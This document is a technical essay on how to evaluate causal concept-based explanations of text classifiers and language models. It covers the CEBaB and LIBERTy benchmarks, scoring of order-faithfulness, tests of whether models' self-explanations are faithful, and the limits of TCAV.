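A more serious limitation is that the new classifier needs direct access to the hidden variable, which a classifier that only reads reviews doesn't have. A simpler argument covers such classifiers in extreme cases. If every red bar in a dataset is horizontal and every green bar is vertical, a network that relies on colour and one that relies on orientation return the same outputs on every image, so no method can tell them apart from these outputs alone. If the data also contain some green horizontal bars, the argument no longer applies, and a careful method may be able to tell the networks apart.

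Gat and colleagues present matching as a way to approximate counterfactuals, but a version that matches reviews by their wording uses only observed texts, outputs and labels. The theorem therefore applies to it, and it fails in the kitchen example too. It pairs a review that criticises the food with a real review that praises the food, and that second review comes from a good night in the kitchen. Its estimate is still 0.30, when the true effect is 0.20.

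The first half of the theorem thus depends on errors that are zero on average, which Gat and colleagues assume rather than prove for any actual method. If the method has an average error of *b*₁ for one change and *b*₂ for the other, the expected difference between its scores is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(c_1 \to c_1') - \mathrm{CaCE}(c_2 \to c_2') + (b_1 - b_2)$$

An error that is the same for both changes doesn't affect their order. The order reverses when a method understates the larger effect, relative to the smaller one, by more than the gap between them. In the example, understating the effect of food by 0.03 and overstating that of service by 0.03 reverses the order, since the scores become 0.27 and 0.28.

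Mediators are one reason to expect errors to differ across concepts. Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to weaken the cough in a patient's description of their symptoms and told it that a cough can affect a sore throat. One rewrite left the sore throat as it was, and another made it milder. The estimated average effect is right only if GPT-4 changes the sore throat as often as a weaker cough really would, and they concede that it may not. The estimate for a symptom without mediators would not have this error.

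They recommend averaging over several counterfactuals, but this reduces only random error. On CEBaB, using ten counterfactuals instead of one lowered the mean error of ChatGPT's rewrites from 0.30 to 0.28 when the prompt included examples. The small gain suggests that much of the remaining error doesn't come from random variation between rewrites, though part of it comes from the human-written references. Toker and colleagues argue that language models edit according to their own assumptions, not the process that produced the text. On their data, such rewrites preserve order less well than matching does.

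### From a property to a score

Order-faithfulness as defined is all or nothing. For their benchmark LIBERTy, whose texts come from a known causal model, Toker and colleagues turned it into a score between 0 and 1. They take one text and two concept changes and subtract one reference effect from the other, class by class. They do the same with the two predicted effects and count the share of classes in which the differences have the same sign. For example:

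| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect if the food becomes bad | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| True effect if the service becomes bad | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| True difference | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Predicted difference | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The signs agree for "positive" and "negative" but not for "neutral", so the score is 2/3. The final score is the average over all texts and pairs of changes. It is stricter than the original definition in one respect, because it concerns effects on individual texts and not just average effects.

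A random explainer scores 0.5 if it draws both predictions from the same distribution, because their difference is then as likely to be positive as negative in every class, whatever the true difference is.

The definition has no rule for ties. Taken literally, it counts a predicted difference of exactly zero as disagreeing with any true difference other than zero. The published scores fit this reading. When the explained model is Llama-3.1, a language model from Meta, explanations based on rewritten texts score only 0.10 on the disease data, far below chance. The rewrites probably often left Llama's output unchanged, so the method predicted no effect for either change. Without such ties, the method would have to be consistently wrong to score this low.

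If predicted ties earn no points, a method that always predicts no effect would score close to 0 wherever the true effects differ, well below a random explainer. Giving half a point for each predicted tie would give both about the same score. Until the rule for scoring ties is clear, a score below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that a method tends to reverse the order.

The global version ranks whole concepts. For each change to a concept, Toker and colleagues add up the absolute average effects over all classes, then average these sums over all the concept's changes. The score is the share of concept pairs that the explanation orders correctly. ConceptSHAP's output needs no conversion here, but its average score is below 0.5 on all three datasets, so its unusual unit can't be the only reason for its poor results.

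A random ranking of seven concepts (21 pairs) again scores 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. A score of 0.62 for a single model is therefore weak evidence that a method works.

Near-ties also affect the global score. On the workplace-violence data, the average size of the individual effects on Llama-3.1 is between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts. The best matching method orders all 21 pairs of concepts correctly for DeBERTa, a smaller model trained for the task, but only 12 for Llama. The lower score for Llama may have more to do with the near-ties than with the method.

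Because the global score averages effects before taking absolute values, opposite effects can cancel. If changing an applicant's gender raised the chance of an interview by 0.2 for half the applicants and lowered it by 0.2 for the rest, gender would get a global score of zero. Toker and colleagues also report a sensitivity measure that would avoid this by taking absolute values first. For the three combinations of model and dataset whose top three concepts they list, the top three are the same and in the same order under both measures, so cancellation seems to matter little there.

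### The concepts a language model names itself

A language model can also explain its own answer in words, and such explanations usually mention some parts of the question and omit others. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, test whether the concepts a model says it used are the ones that move its answer. They give each concept two numbers. The first is its causal effect on the answer:

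$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c'} \sum_{y} P(y \mid x_{c'}) \log \frac{P(y \mid x_{c'})}{P(y \mid x)}$$

Here *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*, and *x* with the subscript *c′* is the question with the concept changed to one of *n* other values. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise, so the effect is unsigned. The second number is the share of the model's explanations, for the original and changed questions, that imply the concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the Pearson correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question.

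In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 chooses between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. It picks the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the candidates' genders are swapped, it picks the other candidate, who is now the woman, 70 per cent of the time. Using natural logarithms, the formula gives this swap an effect of 0.42, but none of the explanations mentions gender.

For the main experiment, Matton and colleagues took 30 questions from a test of social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, rewrote the question with one concept changed or removed, and judged which concepts each explanation cited. The tested models answered every version 50 times. Since most questions contain only a few concepts, Matton and colleagues used a statistical model to pool information across questions, assuming that concepts of the same kind have effects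 of similar size. The table shows the average faithfulness with 90 per cent credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest and weakest model scores highest on both tests, but the intervals overlap so much that this order could easily be due to chance. Newer models have since replaced all three. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) used a different test on newer models and also found that larger ones were not more faithful to begin with, though training could improve them.

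One of the social bias questions shows what the correlation can hide. A rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. One asks for help with the measurements and the other checks the oven, and the question is who is generally incompetent. Each cell gives a concept's effect, then how often the explanations cite it.

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
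| The event | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's score is negative because its explanations always cite a concept with almost no effect and never the one that matters. But GPT-3.5 scores 0.72 even though its explanations hardly ever mention wealth, which affects its answer nearly as much as what the men were doing. Claude's three effects are all 0.03, so there is almost no variation to correlate, and its score of 0.45 probably comes largely from pooling this question with others.

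The individual changes are more informative than the score. Both GPT models almost always answer "undetermined" to the original question and cite its ambiguity. When the rewritten question leaves out the men's wealth, they often pick the man who asked for help, although the question is no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models decline to judge people once the question mentions their social identity. Swapping the men's wealth also reveals a bias, since GPT-3.5 is more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help when he is the rich one.

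Swapping two concepts with nearly equal effects lowers the correlation only slightly, which is an advantage over counting correctly ordered pairs. The correlation also does not require effects and mention rates to share a unit, but for that reason it ignores how often the explanations mention concepts overall. Suppose a question has three concepts with effects of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and the explanations cite the first 2 per cent of the time and the others never. The correlation is 1, even though 98 per cent of the explanations omit the concept that matters most.

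## Which counterfactual should serve as the reference

Every effect measured so far comes from running the explained model on an input and on its counterfactual, the same input with one concept changed. But "the same input" is ambiguous. If the lobster had been terrible, the guest who found the waiter rude might have complained about him at greater length or left out the decor. Nobody can observe what that guest would have written, so a benchmark needs a rule for producing the counterfactual text, and the ranking of explanation methods can depend on this rule.

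For CEBaB, crowdworkers changed one aspect of a review and left the rest alone. Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 make the same kind of edit for their second benchmark. In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues specify the whole process that produces a text, change one concept within it, and run the process again with the same background noise. This generates a new text, called a structural counterfactual, instead of editing the original.

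### Total and direct effects

LIBERTy's CV data consist of personal statements by invented job applicants, and an applicant's gender influences their education. The equation for education is

$$E = \mathrm{round}\big(0.4\,(R + A + G) + \varepsilon_E\big)$$

with the result limited to values from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). *R* and *A* are numerical codes for race and age group, *G* is 0 for women and 1 for men, and the noise term *ε* stands for everything else that affects an applicant's education.

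For a Hispanic woman in the middle age group, *R* and *A* are both 1. If her noise term is 0.5, the formula gives 1.3, which rounds to a bachelor's degree. For a man with the same noise term, it gives 1.7, which rounds to a master's degree. If a benchmark changes this applicant's gender, should her degree change too? The table shows both cases, with plausible values for the other noise terms.

| | Original | Only gender changed | Structural counterfactual |
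|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Female | Male | Male |
| Education | Bachelor's | Bachelor's | Master's |
| Work experience | 6–10 years | 6–10 years | 6–10 years |
| Certificates | No | No | Yes |
| Quality label | Potential hire | Potential hire | Recommended |

The certificate appears in the last column because it depends on education and work experience. In these equations, gender does not directly affect the quality label, so changing gender alone never changes the label.

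The explained model doesn't see the equations, only the text, and it may react to gender in its own way. Write *m* for the original values of the mediators (education and whatever depends on it), and *m′* for the values they take once gender has changed. The two effects on the model's output are

$$\mathrm{Direct}(x) = f(x_{c',\,m}) - f(x), \qquad \mathrm{Total}(x) = f(x_{c',\,m'}) - f(x)$$

Suppose a model gives "recommended" a probability of 20, 22 and 55 per cent for the three statements in the table. The direct effect of gender is then 2 percentage points and the total effect is 35, of which 33 come from the better degree and the certificate.

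An employer who wants to know whether the model treats men and women with the same qualifications differently needs the direct effect. Someone who wants to know how much being a woman disadvantages an applicant, including through her schooling, needs the total effect. An explanation that reports 2 points is correct for only one of these effects and badly wrong for the other. LIBERTy scores methods against the total effect.

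For many applicants, the choice makes no difference. With a noise term of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the woman in the example would have a bachelor's degree as either gender. Changing gender changes the degree for about 39 per cent of applicants, if the second number that Toker and colleagues give for each noise distribution is its standard deviation.

The choice makes no difference on CEBaB either, if one accepts its causal graph. In Gat and colleagues' version, unobserved circumstances influence all four concepts, but no concept influences another. The total and direct effects of food are therefore the same, and an editor who changes only the food produces the correct counterfactual.

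When mediators exist, the editing instructions need to specify whether the total or the direct effect is wanted. In the cough example from the previous section, GPT-4 treated the sore throat inconsistently when the prompt asked for the total effect. When Gat and colleagues asked for the direct effect by telling GPT-4 to keep the sore throat fixed, it did so in both rewrites they print. For the total effect, they suggest weighting the rewrites by the real-world probability of each outcome, which would require knowing how often a weaker cough comes with a milder sore throat.

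### How LIBERTy produces a counterfactual

Toker and colleagues begin with a causal graph that shows which concepts influence which others, and give each concept an equation like the one for education. They draw the noise terms at random and calculate the concepts' values in order, causes before effects. GPT-4o then receives these values, but not the graph, and writes a text that expresses all of them.

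GPT-4o also receives a persona and a template. The persona contains a few facts about the fictional writer, such as a hobby or a family anecdote, and the template sets a structure taken from a real kind of text. Both are noise in the technical sense that no concept influences them. GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, where a language model always chooses the most probable next word, so without a persona and template, each combination of concept values would have only one text, and the texts would all sound alike.

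Temperature zero is needed because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. This randomness would be another, unrecorded noise term, so it could differ between the original and the counterfactual. Toker and colleagues mention averaging over many counterfactuals or using decoding methods that control the randomness as alternatives.

The counterfactual follows from a procedure by Judea Pearl with three steps:

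1. **Abduction** recovers the noise behind the original text. This is usually the difficult step, but Toker and colleagues recorded the noise when they generated the text, so they only have to reuse it.
2. **Action** sets the chosen concept to its new value.
3. **Prediction** recalculates every concept that depends on the changed one, and GPT-4o writes a new text with the old persona and template.

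One example is an interview between a hospital's HR department and James, a 43-year-old nurse in the psychiatric department. The model being explained predicts whether the nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work. Changing James's gender to female also changes the department to intensive care, because in this dataset gender influences where nurses work. Age, years of experience, licence and seniority stay the same.

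The equation for violence gives gender and department a weight of 0.5 each. With an average noise term, James scores 2.0 before rounding, which means physical violence. A woman in the psychiatric department would score 1.5, and the woman in intensive care scores 1.0, which means verbal violence. Half of the total effect on the label is therefore direct, and half goes through the department. A human editor who changed only the gender would miss the half that goes through the department.

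With this procedure, the definition of the individual effect also no longer needs to average over possible texts. Once the persona, the template and the decoding are fixed, only one counterfactual text remains, and the difference between the model's two outputs is the exact effect within this artificial world. Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver" rather than "gold" because the world is artificial.

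| Dataset | What the model predicts | Basis of the causal graph | Basis of the templates | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | None, verbal or physical | A study of nurses in Minnesota | Banks of interview questions | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Known links between symptoms and diseases | 1,310 posts from a medical forum | 932 |
| CV screening | Three levels of applicant quality | US labour statistics | 342 personal statements | 998 |

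The texts average between 311 and 351 words, much longer than CEBaB's reviews. Toker and colleagues trained three of the five explained models (DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5) on each task and only prompted the other two, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o. The eight explanation methods are rewriting by a language model, five kinds of matching, LEACE and ConceptSHAP.

Thirteen annotators checked 349 texts and 312 pairs. They rated the texts 4.77 to 4.92 out of 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency, and the pairs 4.44 for how plausibly the same person could have written both in parallel worlds. They found 94 per cent of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85 per cent in the CVs, perhaps because GPT-4o avoids some sensitive attributes. If a text fails to express a concept, its reference effect is weak evidence about that concept, so the CV results deserve somewhat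 less trust.

### The ranking reverses

On CEBaB, rewriting by a language model clearly predicted the reference effects best. Gat and colleagues report errors averaged over five explained models and the three distances. ChatGPT's error was 0.32 without examples and 0.30 with three. T5, a much smaller model they trained on human edits, had an error of 0.28, and the best matching method had an error of 0.52.

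That matching method uses an encoder, a network that turns each text into a point in space. The encoder was trained specifically for this purpose, to place a review close to ChatGPT's rewrites of it and to real reviews that agree on the other concepts, and far from rewrites that changed the wrong concept. Adding the human-written counterfactuals to the pool of candidates reduced the method's error from 0.52 to 0.09, so its error on CEBaB came mainly from the lack of a good match in the pool.

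Toker and colleagues did not include this encoder in LIBERTy, but several other methods appear in both studies in similar form. CEBaB has five classes and LIBERTy has three, so their errors are on different scales and only the order within a column is meaningful. The CEBaB figures use a single rewritten or matched text, whereas matching on LIBERTy averages over the three closest texts.

| Method | CEBaB, error | LIBERTy, error | LIBERTy, order-faithfulness |
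|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model rewrite, no examples | **0.32** | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching, encoder trained to predict the label | 0.66 | **0.34** | **0.74** |
| Matching on similar concept probabilities | – | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on identical predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, pretrained language model | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
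| Random match | 0.66 | – | – |
| LEACE (disease data only) | – | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Rewriting ranked first on CEBaB but second to last on LIBERTy. The best method on LIBERTy, matching with an encoder trained to predict the label, did no better on CEBaB than picking a random review with the right value of the changed concept.

Averaging over three texts gives matching a small advantage, but not one this large. On CEBaB, even averaging over ten texts lowered the label-trained encoder's error only from 0.66 to 0.53. The order-faithfulness of 0.49 for rewriting also needs some caution, because predicted ties seem to have lowered it.

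### What the two kinds of reference reward

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to where the references come from. People and language models both change a concept by editing the text as little as possible, so on CEBaB a language model scores well by imitating a human editor. On LIBERTy, they argue, it fails because its edits follow its own assumptions rather than the process that produced the data. Matched texts do better because they come from that process.

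Some results on CEBaB fit this explanation. T5 did best after training on human edits, and examples of human edits improved ChatGPT's score slightly. In the second benchmark by Gat and colleagues, where GPT-4 wrote the references, ChatGPT's rewrites had an error of 0.39, again beating the best matching method, which had an error of 0.59.

But Toker and colleagues go too far when they conclude that human-written references measure imitation *rather than* causal effects. The error distance compares the explained model's outputs, not the wording of the texts. A rewrite that shares no phrase with the human edit gets a perfect score if the model produces the same output for both. And if no concept on CEBaB influences another, a careful edit of one concept is a reasonable counterfactual, so a method shouldn't be faulted for imitating it.

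The disease data are an even bigger problem for their explanation. If rewriting failed because language models don't capture how a change in one concept affects others, its error should be highest where concepts influence each other most. Yet its error is highest, at 0.67, on the disease data, where concepts hardly influence each other. Light sensitivity and nasal congestion can each make a headache worse, but the other five symptoms influence no other symptom, so the correct counterfactual for any of those five changes only that symptom. The error is lower, at 0.47, on the workplace data, where gender, race and age each influence several other concepts.

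LIBERTy may instead reward closeness to its own text generator. GPT-4o wrote the originals, the references and all the texts available for matching, while Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote the rewrites. GPT-4o also produces each reference by writing the whole text again from a slightly different list of values, rather than by editing the original. Even at temperature zero, a small change in the prompt can affect every sentence.

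The printed examples show how much can change besides the target concept. In one pair, an applicant's socioeconomic background goes from low to medium, but the new statement also adds mentions of leading teams and raising client engagement. In another, the new text removes a patient's symptom of slight weakness but adds that she finds it hard to keep up with the energy of her niece and nephew. A model might well treat this as a sign of weakness. If it does, the measured effect of removing the symptom includes the effect of adding a sentence that suggests it.

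Some of these side effects could be systematic. If GPT-4o tends to describe more achievements when it writes about better-off applicants, matching would pick up this difference, but a minimal edit would not. LIBERTy's definition counts the difference as part of the concept's effect, because GPT-4o is part of the process that produces the texts. But the difference is irrelevant to someone who wants to explain a model that reads CVs written by people.

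Closeness to the generator can't be the whole explanation either. All five matching methods use texts generated by GPT-4o, but those with general encoders have only slightly lower error than rewriting on average, and higher error on the workplace data (0.51 against 0.47). For GPT-4o on the CV data, rewriting has the lowest error of all methods, with 0.43 against 0.50 for the label-trained encoder.

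Neither explanation accounts for the other half of the reversal, the rise of the label-trained encoder. Such an encoder should place texts with the same label close together. When used to estimate the effect of bad food, it would tend to select a review with bad food and the *same* overall rating, and so predict too small an effect. Its CEBaB results are consistent with this. With DistilBERT as the explained model, its cosine distance was 0.78, worse than the 0.64 for random matches. Toker and colleagues credit its success on LIBERTy to representations that suit the task, but the encoder on CEBaB had the same kind of training. It is unclear why it would fail on CEBaB's reviews and succeed on LIBERTy's texts.

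Two experiments could separate these explanations. The first would also score the methods against human edits of LIBERTy's texts. If rewriting again scored best, the result would be due to the kind of reference, not the length or subject of the texts. The second would reword GPT-4o's instructions without changing any concept and measure how much the explained model's output changes. This would show how much of a reference effect comes merely from writing the text again.

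### Two doubtful points in the results

Toker and colleagues tried four rewriting prompts on the CV data with the three trained models. They call the prompt that names both confounders and mediators the best and use it everywhere else, but it is not the best according to the figures in their January 2026 preprint.

| Prompt | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Only Change | 0.59 | 0.49 |
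| Fix All | **0.54** | **0.58** |
| Fix Confounders | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mediators and Confounders | 0.57 | 0.54 |

"Fix All" beats the chosen prompt on both measures for each of the three models. It is also unclear what "Fix All" asked the language model to do. The description says to keep all other concepts fixed, but the printed prompt says that some may need adjusting because they are causally linked to the changed one.

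If the printed version is correct, a vague hint about causal links worked better than naming each concept's role. If the description is correct, holding the mediators fixed worked better than letting them change, even though the references let them change. Either way, the figures don't support the claim that the prompt with the most causal information works best. The reversal doesn't depend on this, since the label-trained encoder has an average error of about 0.28 on the same data and models.

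That encoder is a DeBERTa network trained to predict the label, and so is one of the explained models. The method's error is 0.16 for the explained DeBERTa model and 0.48 for GPT-4o. Some of the gap could arise because GPT-4o is harder to explain in general. Comparing the method with the runner-up, which matches texts by their concept probabilities, helps to separate this difficulty from any advantage the method gets from having an encoder similar to the explained model.

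| Explained model | Label-trained encoder | Matching on concept probabilities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| T5 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

Both methods do worse on GPT-4o, so it seems harder to explain, but the label-trained encoder's lead also shrinks from 0.18 to 0.04. It is plausible that the encoder and the explained DeBERTa model have learned to represent texts in nearly the same way, though Toker and colleagues did not test this. Texts that the encoder places close together would then get similar outputs from DeBERTa. The method would in effect have a copy of the explained model's internals, which matching supposedly doesn't need.

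If this is right, the average of 0.34 is too optimistic for anyone who wants to explain a large commercial model. The last row is more relevant to them, and there the best method is only slightly ahead of the second best.

### When a concept cannot be absent

Scoring an erasure method requires an input that lacks the concept. The disease data provide one, since every symptom can take the value "absent" and a patient without a fever is an ordinary patient. CEBaB has the value "unknown", which for food means only that the review doesn't mention it, though the guest presumably ate something.

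Gender in the CV data is either female or male, and the equation for education requires one of the two, so the causal model can't determine what an applicant without a gender would have studied. One could use a statement that leaves out the applicant's gender, or average the model's outputs for the male and female versions, but these are different references. Suppose a model gives a man's statement a 50 per cent chance of "recommended", the female version 30 per cent, and a version that doesn't reveal the gender 45 per cent. The effect of erasing his gender is then −5 points if the reference is the version that doesn't reveal it and −10 if the reference is the average, while changing it to female has an effect of −20.

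When concepts are correlated, erasing one with LEACE also removes some information about the others. For example, if men in the data have better degrees, the degree helps to detect gender, so LEACE must remove some information about education to erase gender. The prediction then corresponds neither to the direct effect of gender, which leaves education alone, nor to the total effect, which changes education to a specific new value.

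Even on the disease data, where the reference is clear, LEACE did poorly. Its error averaged 0.65 across the three trained models and ranged from 0.46 for T5 to 0.87 for Qwen.

### Invented causal graphs

One objection to LIBERTy is that its equations are made up. The graph for workplace violence comes from a published study, but no study found that being male adds 0.4 to a person's education on a scale from 0 to 3. A method that does well under these equations might do badly in the real world.

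Toker and colleagues reply that they want to measure effects on the explained model, not on the world. A faithful explanation has to show what the model responds to, whether the model has learned real causes, invented ones or accidental correlations. In the disease data, for example, the disease causes the symptoms, so removing a patient's fever doesn't change which disease they have. It can still change the model's diagnosis, and an explanation should predict that change.

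The reply works for direct effects, because one can change the gender in a statement, hold everything else fixed and see how GPT-4o responds, regardless of the equations. It works less well for total effects, because these also depend on how much the other concepts change, which the equations determine. Suppose gender has no direct effect on GPT-4o's output, but a master's degree raises an applicant's chances. Gender then has a substantial total effect under LIBERTy's weight of 0.4 but would have none under a weight of zero, even though GPT-4o would be the same model.

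LIBERTy can still compare methods fairly if they all try to predict the total effect in this invented world and have some way to get information about that world. Matching can get it from the texts it searches. A language model that rewrites a text without examples has only the prompt, which names the mediators but doesn't include how strongly gender affects them, so its errors are partly about the invented world rather than the explained model. Reporting direct effects as a second reference would separate the two kinds of error, and the texts needed for this are easy to produce with LIBERTy's equations by keeping the mediators at their original values.

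Researchers have also begun to learn such graphs from data. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) infer concept graphs for three language models on tasks that include disease diagnosis and sentiment analysis, using chains of counterfactuals to supplement sparse data. Learning the graph avoids having to invent it, but its accuracy then depends on the quality of the counterfactuals, so it can't serve as an independent check on them.

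*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a position paper on language models, criticises causal interpretations that go beyond the evidence and treats counterfactuals as unverifiable. This is true of CEBaB, where nobody can check what the guest would have written. In LIBERTy, researchers can check every counterfactual by rerunning the equations, but only because the applicants, patients and nurses are fictional.

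## Sensitivity to concept changes

Toker and colleagues also used their counterfactuals to measure how strongly each explained model reacts when a concept changes, which they call sensitivity. Researchers use the same word for the slope of a model's output along a concept's direction in its internal representation, and for whether an explanation changes when the model or the concept does. Only the last of these is a criterion for explanation methods, and it is a weak one.

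### How strongly the model reacts

For each text and concept change, Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, then average these sums. The score ranges from 0 to 2, where 2 means the model always switches from complete certainty about one class to complete certainty about another. The table shows the scores for demographic concepts. Its last column gives the effect on the correct label according to the dataset's equations.

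| | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, workplace | 0.350 | 0.421 | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 | 0.484 |
| Gender, workplace | 1.192 | 0.743 | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 | 1.271 |
| Age, workplace | 0.758 | 0.512 | 1.045 | 0.226 | 0.300 | 1.154 |
| Race, CVs | 0.715 | 0.742 | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| Gender, CVs | 0.432 | 0.398 | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.208 | 0.369 |
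| Age, CVs | 0.613 | 0.513 | 0.503 | 0.397 | 0.355 | 0.913 |

Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, which were only prompted, mostly react less to race, gender and age than the three models trained on the data. The exception is GPT-4o on race in the workplace data, where its score of 0.724 is the highest of the five and well above the label's 0.484. Race influences other concepts in that dataset, so part of GPT-4o's score may come from its reaction to those concepts.

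Toker and colleagues conjecture that the low scores come from post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a language model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. Their full results give this little support. Llama's scores are just as low for the four workplace concepts that aren't demographic, such as department and seniority. On the CV data, GPT-4o's scores for race and education are each 63 per cent of the trained models' average, and its score for certificates is 43 per cent.

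A simpler explanation is that the invented equations make the labels depend heavily on race and age, and the trained models learned from those labels while the prompted models never saw them. Llama's scores might not even reflect the concepts. Because absolute values can't cancel, every accidental difference between two texts raises the score, and a model that reacted only to such differences would score about the same for every concept.

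The last column also indicates how well the models learned the structure of the data in training. Toker and colleagues rank Qwen first, which is right for the workplace data, where its scores differ from the label's by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.23 for DeBERTa. But on the CV data DeBERTa is closer, with an average difference of 0.18, compared with 0.22 for Qwen.

Reporting large effects does not make a method better. A nurse's age strongly affects the correct label (1.154) but has little influence on GPT-4o's output (0.300). An explanation that attributed a large effect to age would therefore misdescribe GPT-4o, even though it would match the equations.

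A model's sensitivity affects how well a benchmark can separate good methods from bad ones. Llama scores about 0.22 on the workplace data, so an explanation that always predicted no change would have an L2 distance and a norm difference of only about 0.15. A benchmark made up of models with such low sensitivity would give good scores to explanations that predict little or no change.

### The slope along a concept direction

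TCAV relies on a slope. Let *a*(*x*) be the network's internal representation of input *x*, *v* the concept activation vector scaled to length 1, and *h*ₖ the rest of the network, which turns the representation into a score for class *k*. Kim and colleagues define the sensitivity of class *k* to concept *C* as the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v$$

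The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs *X*ₖ for which this slope is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

A slope describes what happens after a tiny step, whereas the individual effect (ICaCE) concerns a complete change of the concept. The two can be far apart when the output flattens out. Suppose a classifier computes the probability that a review is positive by applying the sigmoid function

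$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

to a number *z*, which is 6 when the review praises the food and 0 when it doesn't. At 6 the probability is 0.9975 and the slope is only 0.0025. The slope therefore predicts that removing the praise will lower the probability by 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015, but the actual drop is 0.50. An explanation based on the slope would dismiss the concept that makes the difference between near certainty and a coin toss.

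Kim and colleagues avoid this particular error by taking the slope of the logit, *z*, instead of the probability. The logit's slope is 1 everywhere in the example, which correctly predicts that the logit will fall by 6. But the same fall in the logit can change the probability by very different amounts. The probability falls by 0.50 when the logit goes from 6 to 0, but by only 0.0025 when it goes from 12 to 6.

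Earlier parts of the network can also flatten the logit. If a classifier counts praise only up to a limit of 3, the logit's slope with respect to praise is zero for a review with a praise level of 5, even though removing all the praise would lower the logit by 3.

Even where the output is linear, calculating the effect of a concept change requires knowing how far the representation moves. Changing the food from bad to good might move it ten times as far as changing the noise level, in which case equal slopes would mean a tenfold difference in effect. The concept vector doesn't give this distance because its length is 1 by definition.

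Counting only the signs of the slopes discards still more information. Suppose one concept has a slope of 0.001 on all of 100 zebra photographs, while another has a slope of 5 on 60 of them and −0.1 on the other 40. TCAV gives the first concept a score of 1.0 and the second 0.6, although the second has an average slope of 2.96, almost 3,000 times as large. Similarly, a score of 0.5 can belong to a concept that hardly matters or to one that strongly raises the class score in half the photographs and strongly lowers it in the rest.

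Abraham and colleagues' TCAV concept vectors couldn't distinguish praise from complaints in restaurant reviews. The original TCAV paper, by Kim and colleagues, also describes relative vectors, which separate two concepts from each other, such as brown hair from black hair. A relative vector that separated praise of the food from complaints about it would suit a change from good to bad much better.

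### Random concepts and misleading captions

If an explanation depends on what a concept means, replacing the concept's examples with random ones should change the explanation. But it may not, because a linear classifier trained on two random sets of photographs will still find some boundary between them, and TCAV will still return a score.

Kim and colleagues therefore train many vectors for each concept, typically 500, each with a different batch of random photographs for contrast. The scores of a meaningless concept should average 0.5, because its direction is arbitrary. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5 in a t-test. In one layer of an image classifier, for example, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept.

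The test excludes meaningless concepts but not unimportant ones. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 500 has a standard error of 0.0045, so an average score of 0.52 would pass easily. The test varies only the random photographs, so it barely measures how much the score depends on the choice of the concept's own examples. It also doesn't protect against correlated concepts. In the experiment with coloured bars by Goyal and colleagues, TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0 when colour had no effect. Such a score would pass the test if it were consistent across training runs.

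Kim and colleagues also tested whether TCAV's results change when the model does. They wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them. The networks' training data differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption, from never to always. They then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to find out whether it had learned to use the image or the caption.

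For cabs, the accuracy stayed high in all four networks, and TCAV always rated the picture above the caption. For cucumbers, the accuracy rose with the share of random captions, as did TCAV's score for the picture. Fifty people did much worse using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter to a classification. They identified the more important of the two concepts 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

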